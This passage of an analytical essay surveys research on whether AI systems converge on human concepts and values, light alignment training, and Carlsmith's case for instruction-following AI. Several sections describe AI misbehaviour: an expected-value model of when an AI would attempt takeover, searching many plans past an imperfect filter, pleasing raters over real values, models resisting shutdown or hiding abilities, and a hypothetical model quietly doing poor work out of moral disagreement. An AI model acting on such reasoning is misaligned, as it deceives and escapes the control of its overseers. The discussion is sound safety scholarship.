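Three of the six match, so the score is 0.5. If we compare the two nearest neighbours instead, the score rises to 1, because in both networks each animal's neighbours are the other two animals and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles. The networks therefore group the six things into the same kinds, but have the same nearest neighbour for only half of them.

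With *k* = 5, every list contains all the other items, so any two networks would score 1. Two unrelated networks would average *k*/(*n* − 1) by chance, which is 0.2 for one neighbour and 0.4 for two. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, so chance would have given about 0.01. Their score of 0.16 was about sixteen times that, but the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten.

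### Correcting for chance

Large networks can get higher similarity scores than small ones for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures of overall similarity give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and these scores rise as the networks use more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so chance alone will usually give the larger pair a higher best score.

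Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data. They paired each image with a random caption, found the best match between layers again, and repeated this many times. They then took a threshold, τ, that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time, and made it the new zero:

corrected score = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the observed score is below τ

If a pair of networks scored 0.16 and τ was 0.02, for example, the corrected score would be 0.14/0.98, or about 0.14.

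They applied the correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision network. Before the correction, a popular measure that compares all the similarities at once had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the overall layout, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

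*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in that comparison. The nearest-neighbour score measures small neighbourhoods and ignores exact distances, while the measures that lost their trend cover the whole layout and depend on distances or something like them. Either the difference in scale or the difference in the use of distances could explain the result.

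To separate them, they needed a measure that covers the whole layout but ignores distances. They connected all the items in each network using the shortest possible total length of links. For 1,024 items this takes 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks. After the same correction, all 204 pairs scored above chance, and more capable models again tended to agree more. Pairs that scored high on this measure nearly always scored high on nearest neighbours too.

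Next they required the distances to match. If a shared link was *r* times as long in one network as in the other, after adjusting for overall scale, they gave it a weight of *r* to the power −1/*t*, where a smaller *t* is stricter. A link whose lengths differed by 10% would have a weight of 0.91 at *t* = 1, 0.39 at *t* = 0.1 and almost nothing at *t* = 0.01. The railway measure kept 83% of its original value at *t* = 1, 35% at *t* = 0.1 and under 6% at *t* = 0.01, and the nearest-neighbour score fell similarly.

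Some fall was inevitable, since a strict enough test would lower any score short of perfect agreement. But capable models also gradually lost their advantage as the test became stricter, which is more revealing. So these networks seem to be converging on which things are most similar, but not on how similar they are. That could matter for values, because a machine might agree with us that an insult and a stabbing are both ways to hurt someone, and still treat them as much more similar than we do.

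### Broad agreement and fine disagreement

In the six-item example, the wolf ended up near the dogs because no other item resembled it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that 1,024 items were still too few to avoid this problem. With more items to choose from, each network can find closer matches, and the networks' matches may differ. For a picture of a car, a vision network might find another car in the same pose, while a language model might find a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

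They searched for the original items' neighbours in a pool of 15 million others. Agreement about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and about the single nearest from 0.058 to 0.001. The larger pool alone doesn't explain the drop, because pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between pictures and text held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the pool, so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items. The earlier studies' neighbourhoods of ten items out of 1,024 also covered about 1%, so those studies had measured broad agreement, including the kind that Gröger and colleagues had called local.

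One possible explanation is that short captions leave out too much. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped at first, but the gains stopped by 100 to 250 words. In ranking all the similarities between pictures, language models agreed with vision networks only 51–58% as much as vision networks agreed with one another. Yet language models from different companies agreed almost perfectly with each other about fine differences within a category, such as which of two huskies is more like a third. Both kinds of network had learned fine distinctions but organised them differently.

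The upward trend may also be ending. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models with a vision network and found that recent models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer matched it more closely. The trend partly continued for scores on two older tests of language ability.

Whether fine disagreement matters depends on the task. Mastrogiovanni proposed that robots working together need to settle only the differences that would change the outcome. A machine that has to keep dogs off the road can do so whether it thinks of a husky as almost a wolf or almost a poodle. But many moral distinctions are fine ones. A surgeon and an attacker both cut people with knives, and two friends may tease each other in words that a bully would use. A machine with the right broad categories could still go badly wrong in such cases. However, these experiments compare networks that only see with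 networks that only read. Many current models do both, and may learn distinctions that neither kind would learn alone.

### Agents that learn by acting

None of these networks had to act in the world they represented. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as still "largely unexplored" for models that predict the effects of actions. Two other studies from 2026 looked at systems that act.

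Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent to move around a small grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys. It could take six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. The agent learned by imitating up to 10,000 demonstrations by a program, each paired with an instruction such as "pick up the blue key". It started with no knowledge of the words and learned about them only through the actions that went with them.

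The researchers then compared how the agent and several language models represented all 108 possible instructions. The agent's agreement with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours was between 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 0.13 for random vectors. Agreement among the three language models was 0.83 to 0.93. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

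The agreement was much lower for the single nearest neighbour, at 0.04 to 0.05. The structure of the instructions may explain most of this. They combine six phrases, such as "pick up" and "escape from", with three kinds of object and six colours, so each phrase appears in 18 instructions. Suppose two networks both grouped instructions by phrase, but the neighbours within each group were random. An instruction's 15 nearest neighbours would then come from the same 17 instructions in both networks, and on average the networks would share 15/17 of them, or 0.88. For the single nearest neighbour, the average would be 1/17, or 0.06. The real scores were lower than both. The agent and the language models may therefore both separate activities such as picking things up and escaping, but have little else in common in how they represent the instructions.

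People also chose the instructions, and the words already divide the world into keys, balls, things to fetch and things to avoid, so the agent did not have to discover these divisions. A network that had never learned to act might also represent instructions similarly if they had words in common, and random vectors do not control for that. A better test would be to train an agent without any words, then compare how it represented scenes with how language models represented descriptions of the same scenes.

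Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, tested whether scenes that a model represents as similar also call for similar movements. From each recording of a robot arm at work, they took one camera image with its instruction, and the path that the robot's hand then followed. The more closely the similarities between a model's representations of scenes matched the similarities between movements, the better the model tended to control a simulated robot, with a correlation of 0.72 across 12 models. Among eight models that had not yet learned to control robots, this match predicted later success fairly well, while their ability to answer questions about pictures did not.

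So a representation that is good for describing a scene may not be good for acting in it. The body may matter as well. Recordings from two different one-armed robots gave similar results, but when Xie and colleagues scored three models built for two-armed robots on recordings from a one-armed robot, the correlation with success fell from 0.999 to 0.246. Three models are too few to establish much, but we would expect this result if the concepts a mind finds useful depended partly on its body.

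### Shared world or shared upbringing

Bosch and colleagues offer a rival explanation for why networks develop such similar representations. Their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis holds that representations are similar where the conditions of learning overlap. These conditions include a system's senses, surroundings, goals and means of action, and how much energy it can use. Most networks in these studies learned from sentences that people wrote or photographs that people took, usually of places where people live. Developers then trained many of them on tasks that matter to people, such as naming objects. Some representations might be universal, but only because every system happened to face the same demand.

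The two hypotheses differ most in how they explain the remaining differences between models. Huh and colleagues adapted the first line of *Anna Karenina* to say that strong models are all alike, while each weak model is weak in its own way. On that view, most differences are errors, and better models will make fewer of them. Bosch and colleagues think that equally good systems can differ for good reasons. For example, a network that recognises dog breeds detects different features from one that finds tumours, but neither represents the world less accurately.

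The results of Koepke and colleagues fit this second view better. If the differences between language models and vision networks were errors, language models from different companies would be unlikely to make the same ones. Huh and colleagues could reply that even 500 words leave out most of what is in a picture, so the two kinds of network still have different information. They also admitted that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence even if the shared world had no effect.

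*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans, often of people reading or listening to the same text. Several studies found that larger language models predicted brain activity better. In one, the advantage shrank or reversed once the researchers corrected for larger models having more numbers to make predictions with. In another, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, did nearly as well as models trained on billions. The reviewers see the evidence as broadly favourable to the Platonic hypothesis. But human brains may not be an independent check. People and language models both learn from human language, so Bosch and colleagues would expect them to agree too.

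To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would need systems that receive the same information but learn different tasks. They could record a forest with ultrasonic microphones and with ordinary and ultraviolet cameras, then give all the recordings to two families of networks. One family would learn hundreds of tasks that matter to a bat, such as finding moths by their echoes and judging which gaps are wide enough to fly through, while the other would learn hundreds that matter to a hiker, such as following a path and noticing that a companion is tired. The researchers would then make the networks larger and add more tasks of each kind. At each stage, they would measure how much the two families overlapped in the ten nearest neighbours they gave each scene in a pool of millions.

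If the Platonic hypothesis is right, agreement between the families should keep rising until it is about as high as agreement within each family. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that it will level off well below that, with the bat networks still agreeing with one another about the scenes where they differ from the hiker networks. Bosch and colleagues call for tests of this kind, using data, designs and goals further from human ones. They doubt that a bee with more brain and more data would develop human representations.

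Today's language models would share many of our concepts on either hypothesis, because they learn from our words. The difference would matter more for future machines that learned mostly from their own experience, for instance by trading with other machines or running a chemical plant. These machines should still arrive at concepts like ours on the Platonic view, if they were capable enough and did enough different things, whereas on the Umwelt view they might never need some of our concepts, such as grief.

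### Having a concept and being moved by it

A machine could understand very well what people value and use that understanding to deceive them. The scores in this section would not reveal this, because they measure which things a network groups together, not how it uses the groups. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a similar problem about meaning. If an internal state becomes active for dogs, and also for horses in bad light, we can't tell from its activity alone whether it stands for "dog" and sometimes activates in error, or stands for "dog or badly lit horse". They argue that we also have to look at how the rest of the system uses the state and what counts as success for the system. We would have to do the same to find out whether a concept of human values guides a machine's choices.

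This is why Wentworth's second estimate was so much lower than his first. Developers can't reward a system directly for doing what people value. They have to use a stand-in, such as the approval of people who rate its answers. Those raters may like long answers, for instance, or miss mistakes in subjects they know little about.

Suppose the concept of what people value correctly predicts 90% of the ratings, while a detailed model of the raters, including their habits, predicts 95%. Over 20 ratings, the detailed model gets about one more right, and a system that already had the concept of human values might use that concept. Over 20,000 ratings, the detailed model gets about a thousand more right, and training would favour a system that pleased the raters. So the data must be good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal the raters' habits. Wentworth warned that data meeting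 both requirements might not exist.

He still thought success by this route would be the best possible case, because the AI would pursue human values themselves rather than an approximation of them. The failure he most expected was a system that only seemed to work. If developers try many kinds of training and keep the AIs that seem to behave well, they will also keep any that are merely good at appearing to. An AI that cared about people and one that had learned what raters like would give the same answers most of the time, and he knew of no sure way to tell them apart.

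## The view that light training is enough, whether or not values converge

Developers have turned base models into polite, helpful assistants with surprisingly little training. Some people conclude that similarly light training can make a capable AI safe, whatever its senses or body. They may think that a model has already absorbed human values from human writing, so later training only has to bring them out. Or they may think that a model can be safe without human values, provided it follows instructions and refuses to do certain dangerous things.

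These claims need different evidence. If models turned out to have no human values, the claim about human writing would be false, but they might still follow instructions safely.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to produce a good assistant. They took a base model with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of its connections) and fine-tuned it on just 1,000 prompts with good answers, without any reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote about 200 themselves. People then compared assistants' answers to 300 new prompts. They judged the model's answer at least as good as the one from GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the figure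 was 65%.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

The hypothesis does not mention values. "Alignment" in its name means roughly getting a model to answer as users would like, and researchers often don't explain clearly how this relates to values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on people's preferences as a stand-in for values.

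The hypothesis leads to human values only if the base model already contains good values in some form and a few examples are enough to select them. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a reason to take this seriously. Natural selection could not have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model already has concepts like honesty and helpfulness before developers start work on its goals, so training can attach goals to those concepts. Carlsmith thinks this makes human concepts more likely to shape a model's motivations, though he accepts that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

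But pretraining supplies material for cruel characters as well as kind ones, and the training examples have to select one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the examples seem to have done this only roughly. Of the 1,000 examples, 13 contained a full or partial refusal of a harmful request. When the researchers tried 30 sensitive prompts, the model responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The model had apparently learned an assistant's manner better than its judgment, though 30 prompts are too few for precise estimates.

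### How much the later training adds

Later studies found that the hypothesis was too simple even as an account of models' abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples and, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". In mathematics, a handful of examples taught the right style, but the models kept getting better at solving problems as they were trained on more. Further training also helped them use knowledge they had not learned in pretraining.

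Safety may be one of the easier things to add to a model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) examined how much of a trained model's improvement came from superficial changes, roughly those that restyle its wording and leave its deeper processing alone. Such changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but not for harder tests of mathematics and truthfulness. This could mean that safety is easy to teach, or that the safety tests mostly measured wording.

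Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms in the hypothesis with a quantity:

C(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on task *T*, given the model *θ*

The program can contain anything that adapts the model, such as training examples, changes to its parameters or a prompt. If a task needs a very long program without the model and a short one with it, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

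They measured this for solving mathematical problems, translating and following instructions. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. The true minimum may be lower, because nobody can be sure they have found the shortest program. A model fresh from pretraining needed a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to perform at its best. After the developers trained the model further, far shorter programs achieved the same performance. So pretraining seems to make strong performance possible, and later training to greatly shorten the program needed to get it. This fits both Zhou and colleagues' success with 1,000 examples and the later finding that more examples help.

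A small amount of information can make a large difference to values. An actor who knows *Othello* by heart needs to hear only one word to play Iago instead of Desdemona. Twenty bits are enough to pick one character out of a million, and 151 kilobytes is about 1.2 million bits. If safety training adds little information, the base model could probably already play a decent character. But without the training it might not have done so, and it might not stay in character afterwards. For the same reason, other people can undo such training fairly easily, because a little more training can bring back behaviour the developers had suppressed.

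### Training one value changes others

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested values more directly. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its models should behave. They trained separate copies of four base models, each copy on several thousand examples of a single value, and checked what happened to the other values. They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

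Suppose *a* is how well the original model's choices fit some second value, from 0 to 1, and *a*′ is how well they fit it after training on the first value. The effect of the training is then:

G = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the fit improves, or (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it gets worse

If training a model to be patient raised its score for honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, G would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because the training closed half the remaining gap. If the score fell from 0.6 to 0.3, G would be −0.3/0.6, or −0.5.

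The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Liu and colleagues predicted this effect much better by comparing the model's internal activity when it followed each value with its activity when it violated that value. The best of these measures reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 or so. They also mention earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

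This is mixed evidence for the claim that pretraining supplies human values. Models from different developers agreed closely about which values are alike (the average correlation was 0.84), so they may well learn similar value concepts. However, all of them learned from human writing. Bringing out one value can also weaken another that the developers wanted, in ways nobody could have guessed from the values' names.

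### Carlsmith's case for safety without shared values

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives. They think the world it would like best would contain almost nothing we value, and that a superintelligent AI could bring that world about. Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, replied that the drives may well be strange. He also grants that if a very powerful AI pursued even slightly wrong goals for the distant future as hard as it could, the result would be roughly worthless to us. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build an AI like that.

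Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI whose values are so good that we could let it shape the whole future without correction. Carlsmith points out that, by the usual arguments, even this AI would take over the world, because power would help it do good. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and that reject what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, escaping their developers' control or seizing power.

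For this purpose, how the AI judges actions matters more than which distant outcomes it likes. An honest person refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later, because they are not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith hopes that an AI could treat rogue behaviour in the same way. An AI that wanted to minimise the number of machines that ever resist shutdown might have a reason to seize power and stop them, whereas one that simply refuses to resist its own shutdown would not.

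Even an AI that wanted power might not try to take it. On Carlsmith's account, its choice depends on how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it wants to avoid failing and how averse it is to the steps involved. Suppose, for illustration, that it values its best permitted option at 50, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at −100, and that its dislike of the necessary lying takes off 30 either way. If *p* is its chance of success, trying is worth:

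100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) − 30 = 200*p* − 130

This is more than 50 only if *p* is above 0.9. Without the dislike of lying, the AI would try whenever *p* was above 0.75. If the dislike subtracted 50 or more, the AI would never gain by trying.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI with many drives will have at least one it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more. Carlsmith replies that this leads to a takeover attempt only if trying has almost no downside for the AI. Developers can also lower its chance of success by limiting what it can do. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still restrain and which could help make their successors safe.

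### Strange cats and slightly wrong honesty

Carlsmith compares such an AI with a program that picks out photographs of cats. The program doesn't see as we do, and it can be fooled by tiny changes to a photograph that would not fool a human. Yet it usually recognises cats well, including in kinds of photographs that were not in its training data. Picking the actions that follow an instruction may be a similar task, and an AI might do it well enough even if its method were strange.

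He makes the same point by comparing an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the concepts differ in a case that matters, and in a way that leads it to do something terrible. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little. If Bob and Sally agree about every ordinary case, and we trust Sally in an unusual one, a small difference between their concepts is little reason to expect Bob to cheat us.

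This view is a good reply to anyone who thinks a strange mind must be dangerous. It also makes the argument about umwelts less urgent. A robot that perceived people only as patches of heat might have an odd concept of injury and still reliably stop before hitting anyone.

The comparison with cats is weaker for an agent that looks for ways around its own limits, because a program that sorts photographs doesn't search for the ones it is most likely to misclassify. Suppose an AI has a filter that wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. If the AI searches through 5,000 harmful plans that would serve its goal, and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

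Carlsmith recognizes this problem, which people call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that wants to make money and refuses to lie may find a way to cheat its customers without saying anything false. He expects the problem to be worst when the AI has many routes to power, because the developers have to block them all. He also worries about how strongly to train the refusals. The AI will lie when enough is at stake if they are too weak, but absolute refusals may make it so careful to avoid anything that might count as a lie that it is no longer useful. An AI with absolute refusals might also build a second AI that lies on its behalf, or adopt a new theory of the world in which its old concept of lying no longer clearly applies, like Sotala's flat creature when it discovers height.

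Carlsmith's greatest concerns are about testing. Developers can train and test an AI safely only while it has no real chance to go rogue. They then have to rely on it to behave the same way once it does have one. If it behaves well just to pass the tests, they will learn little from the results. Even an AI that isn't pretending could change when it has more power or faces a new kind of situation. Carlsmith thinks strange motives make these problems harder because they make an AI's behavior harder to predict. He believes relying on superintelligent machines with alien drives might work, but writes that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it." He argues that strangeness alone does not doom us, which is a much weaker claim than that light training is enough.

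An AI that follows instructions is only as good as the people who give them. One that obeyed a dictator and let the dictator shut it down would not be rogue in Carlsmith's sense. Developers therefore also want models to refuse some requests, and to do that a model needs some way to tell which instructions it should not follow.

### A thin veneer

Minai objects that developers first train a very capable base model and only then try to civilise it. He compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves, and thinks it is worse because the model already has vast knowledge. The result, he says, is "a thin veneer of civility over a wild, toxic nature", and that nature may show through unexpectedly when people use the model.

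The comparison with wolves misdescribes base models. They learn from human writing, including much moral advice, so they are more like someone who grew up alone in an enormous library. The comparison also suggests that a base model has a single true nature beneath its later training, when it can continue text as a nurse or as a poisoner. Minai's practical worry doesn't depend on a single true nature, though. If later training only makes the nurse more likely, someone can still get the model to write as the poisoner.

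Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, explains in more detail why the veneer might be thin. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms often agree, but they can conflict, as when a helpful answer would be dangerous. Millière argues that training on human preferences gives a model separate habits for following each norm, but no good way to decide between them. When the norms conflict, the wording of the request determines which habit the model follows. Someone who wants to misuse the model can therefore word a request so that helpfulness seems more pressing than the danger.

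People fall for similar tricks. An employee may break a security rule because someone posing as a colleague claims to need a file before a deadline. Millière thinks people are much harder to fool when they have time to think, because they can ask what would happen if they refused, or whether they could help in a safer way. He wants models to do the same. A model would have to notice that two norms conflict, judge how much each matters in the situation, reach a reasoned decision and act on it.

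Until models can do this, he expects developers to keep fixing weaknesses one at a time, after someone has found them. Removing dangerous knowledge would not solve the problem, since a model often needs that knowledge to recognise a harmful request. In early 2025 he found that models trained to reason step by step still had the weakness. They sometimes mentioned a safety concern in their reasoning but did not act on it in their answers. He was more hopeful about training models to reason explicitly about safety rules, which had reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals.

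The models he tested are old, so we can't infer from his evidence how often current ones fail. But his diagnosis matters for both claims. If a model had absorbed human values from its training text, we might expect it to have absorbed some of the judgment people use when their values conflict. Carlsmith's AI needs that judgment too, because people's instructions will sometimes conflict with one another or with what the AI refuses to do.

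### What a model learns from examples

Suppose you always choose doctors who take time to explain your treatment, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned from your choices might recommend doctors who explain things well, or it might just recommend family doctors. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this example in *Deep Value Benchmark* to introduce a test of which of these patterns language models follow.

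The researchers showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a deeper value and a surface preference always went together. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and has a formal manner to one that is fair and has an informal manner. The researchers then swapped the manners and asked whether the user would choose a harmless but informal tool or a fair but formal one. The score was the share of questions in which the model chose the option that matched the deeper value, so random guessing would score 0.5.

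Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30, which means they followed the surface preference about seven times in ten. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 0.25, and telling the models to go by the deeper value raised it only to 0.33. Yet the models did well on a separate task in which the researchers told them which value was involved, so they seem to have understood the values but failed to work out which one explained the user's choices.

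The low score is less damning than it looks. The user's choices fitted both explanations equally well, so a model that answered "formal" had not made a logical error. The study also doesn't show how often people would choose the deeper value, because the people who predicted a user's choices knew which value the user favoured. It tested whether models could infer another person's values from examples in a prompt, rather than testing the models' own values, and fine-tuning might have a different effect. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better.

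The result still raises a problem for anyone who hopes that a few good examples will bring out human values. Zhou and colleagues deliberately gave their 1,000 answers a uniform style, so kind answers nearly always had the same helpful tone. A model could learn the tone and little else, and its developers might not notice until it gave an unkind answer in that tone.

### Preferences that nobody intended

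Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to please whatever gives the reward. Suppose the grader rewards confident answers, while users would rather know when the model is unsure. A model that had learned to please the grader would sound confident even when it was unsure. Carlsmith mentions AIs that end up caring only about something like reward as one way training could go wrong.

If this happened, good values from pretraining might not survive the training that came next. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to make models more capable, so values instilled by light training at one stage may have to last through much heavier training at another. It would also be a problem for Carlsmith's approach, since a model that follows instructions to get its grader's approval may stop when it thinks nobody is grading.

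A model may also develop preferences that nobody trained it to have. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were consistent. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, for example, it should also prefer A to C. A model that chose at random would make circular choices (A over B, B over C, and C over A) for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models were more consistent, as if they ranked all the outcomes on a single scale.

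Consistent preferences need not be good ones, since Bostrom's sand-counter could have perfectly consistent preferences. Minai reports that some of the preferences Mazeika and colleagues found were disturbing, and that in some cases models valued themselves above humans. He suspects that biases in the training data were responsible. If so, pretraining on human writing gave the models values that most people would reject.

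It is less clear whether these preferences guide what the models do. Someone who says in a questionnaire that they would save a painting from a fire before a stranger might act differently in a real fire. If the preferences did guide action, Carlsmith would have reason to worry, because he would mostly like AIs to have no lasting preferences of their own about how the world should turn out.

### When models act

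A better test of a model's values is how it acts when they are challenged. Liu and colleagues adopt the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that values are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. The reasoning models that Millière tested sometimes failed by that standard, because they wrote down a safety concern and then acted against it. This counts against the claim that training only needs to bring out values a model already has, at least if we judge those values by what the model writes. It also counts against relying on such training to produce Carlsmith's AI, which would have to act on its refusals.

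Carlsmith accepts that models have sometimes been willing to deceive people, resist shutdown or hide what they can do. In 2025 he observed that they mostly did so for reasons people could understand, such as being helpful or finishing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal of its own. He also thinks that anyone who learns from models' bad behaviour should learn from their good behaviour too, since fairly basic training has produced models that behave well in many situations unlike those they trained on. This good behaviour is some of the best evidence that light training is enough, but most of it comes from situations in which a model had no real chance to seize power.

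Human-like motives are also a problem for anyone who holds both claims. The more a model cares about right and wrong for its own sake, the more reasons it may have to disobey. For example, a model that cared about animals might quietly do poor work for a company that kept hens in tiny cages, as a human employee with the same doubts might. The company would need the model either to do its honest best or to refuse openly.

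### Would a body have helped?

These methods leave a model's senses and means of action unchanged, but their failures don't by themselves show that the model needed a body. Most of the failures have close human parallels. Children learn to please teachers instead of learning the lesson, and people who think lying is wrong still tell lies, even though all of them have bodies and most have felt pain and known friendship.

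The same failures could appear in a robot. If its developers rewarded it whenever a supervisor looked pleased, the reward would encourage it to learn what pleases supervisors, however good its cameras were. Ashkinaze and colleagues studied examples that fit more than one explanation, and Millière studied conflicting norms. Neither study compared minds with different senses.

Perception would be a better explanation if a model's mistakes were mostly about things that people seldom put into words. For example, a model might handle fraud and insults well but misjudge how long someone could comfortably hold an awkward position. That would be a case of schmonesty, in which a concept learned from text differs from the one people learn by having bodies. None of these studies looked for that pattern.

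Some of Minai's own proposals also don't depend on a body. He suggests teaching a machine ethics from the start, which developers could do without making it more like an animal. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which training on specially written material about good behaviour, before the usual later stages, produced models whose good behaviour was harder to disrupt. These results are evidence against leaving values until last, and they came from models that learned from text.

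## Do people with different senses or bodies value different things?

If values depend on senses and bodies, people who have never seen anything, and the very few who have never felt pain, should value some things differently from everyone else. These cases are the nearest thing to an experiment, because nobody could ethically raise identical children with different senses. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) points out that most people have so much of both their genes and their experience in common that it is hard to tell what each contributes. A girl born blind has human genes, grows up in a family, hears the same language as her sighted sister and may go to the same school, but she lacks the experience of seeing.

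Comparing blind and sighted people still doesn't quite isolate the effect of lacking sight. Parents may treat a blind child differently, and in people born blind, brain areas that normally process sight start to respond to language.

If values depend on what an agent can sense and do, people who lack a sense or ability should differ from others mainly in the values tied to it. People who can't feel pain, for instance, should care less than others about physical pain but about as much about loneliness. The views based on evolution, reason, social life and a shared world all predict that values will be much the same, because people with a missing sense still have human ancestors, can reason, live among others and inhabit the same world. Finding similar values would therefore count against the first view but wouldn't help us choose among the other four. The claim that light training makes an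 AI safe makes no prediction about people's values.

### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say "marigolds are yellow" and still believe that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what blind people know about how animals look. They asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For some tasks they also tested 35 sighted people online.

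Blind and sighted people sorted the animals in similar ways by shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but not by colour (0.35). Only the sighted people put the flamingo with the pig and the polar bear with the swan.

If blind people had mainly memorised descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because it is the easiest of the three to put into words. On a measure of how consistently sighted people described their groups, colour scored 0.47 and shape 0.11. Kim and colleagues think blind people instead worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, but it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. This works badly for colour, since close relatives such as polar bears and grizzlies can be different colours.

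Blind people also made fewer fine distinctions. When participants ordered animals by size, sighted individuals agreed with the online group's order 81% of the time on average, and blind individuals 50%. A later study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, similarly found that when blind and sighted people mimed and described things, they shared a lot of knowledge but differed in the details, most of all for animals.

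Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that comes closer to the question of values, which the results above don't address. When blind people judged how similar common objects were, they were less likely than sighted people to consider colour, even if they knew that bananas, say, are yellow. Colour mattered less to them, as the first view predicts, though only for something minor. A blind man may still have good reason to care about colour as a means, for example when he picks a tie that other people will see.

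### How people born blind understand others

Sighted babies learn a lot about other people by watching their faces and following their gaze. A baby born blind can't do either, and she has never experienced sight, as most people around her have. So she might grow up with a different idea of what goes on in other people's minds.

Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of 10 blind and 22 sighted adults while they listened to stories. In the first experiment, some stories were about what people believed and others were about physical records such as photographs. In the second, the characters formed beliefs by seeing or by hearing, or had bodily feelings such as hunger. The brain areas that usually respond to other people's thoughts were in the same places in both groups and responded in the same way, even to stories about seeing.

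The result bears on the theory that we understand others by replaying their experiences in our own minds, much as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest early humans did. Blind participants had no experience of sight to replay. Yet Bedny and Saxe describe a woman blind from birth who defined "to dazzle" as to "make it so bright that you can't see for a second". She may have built this understanding from what people had told her and from experiences she did have, such as a sudden loud noise.

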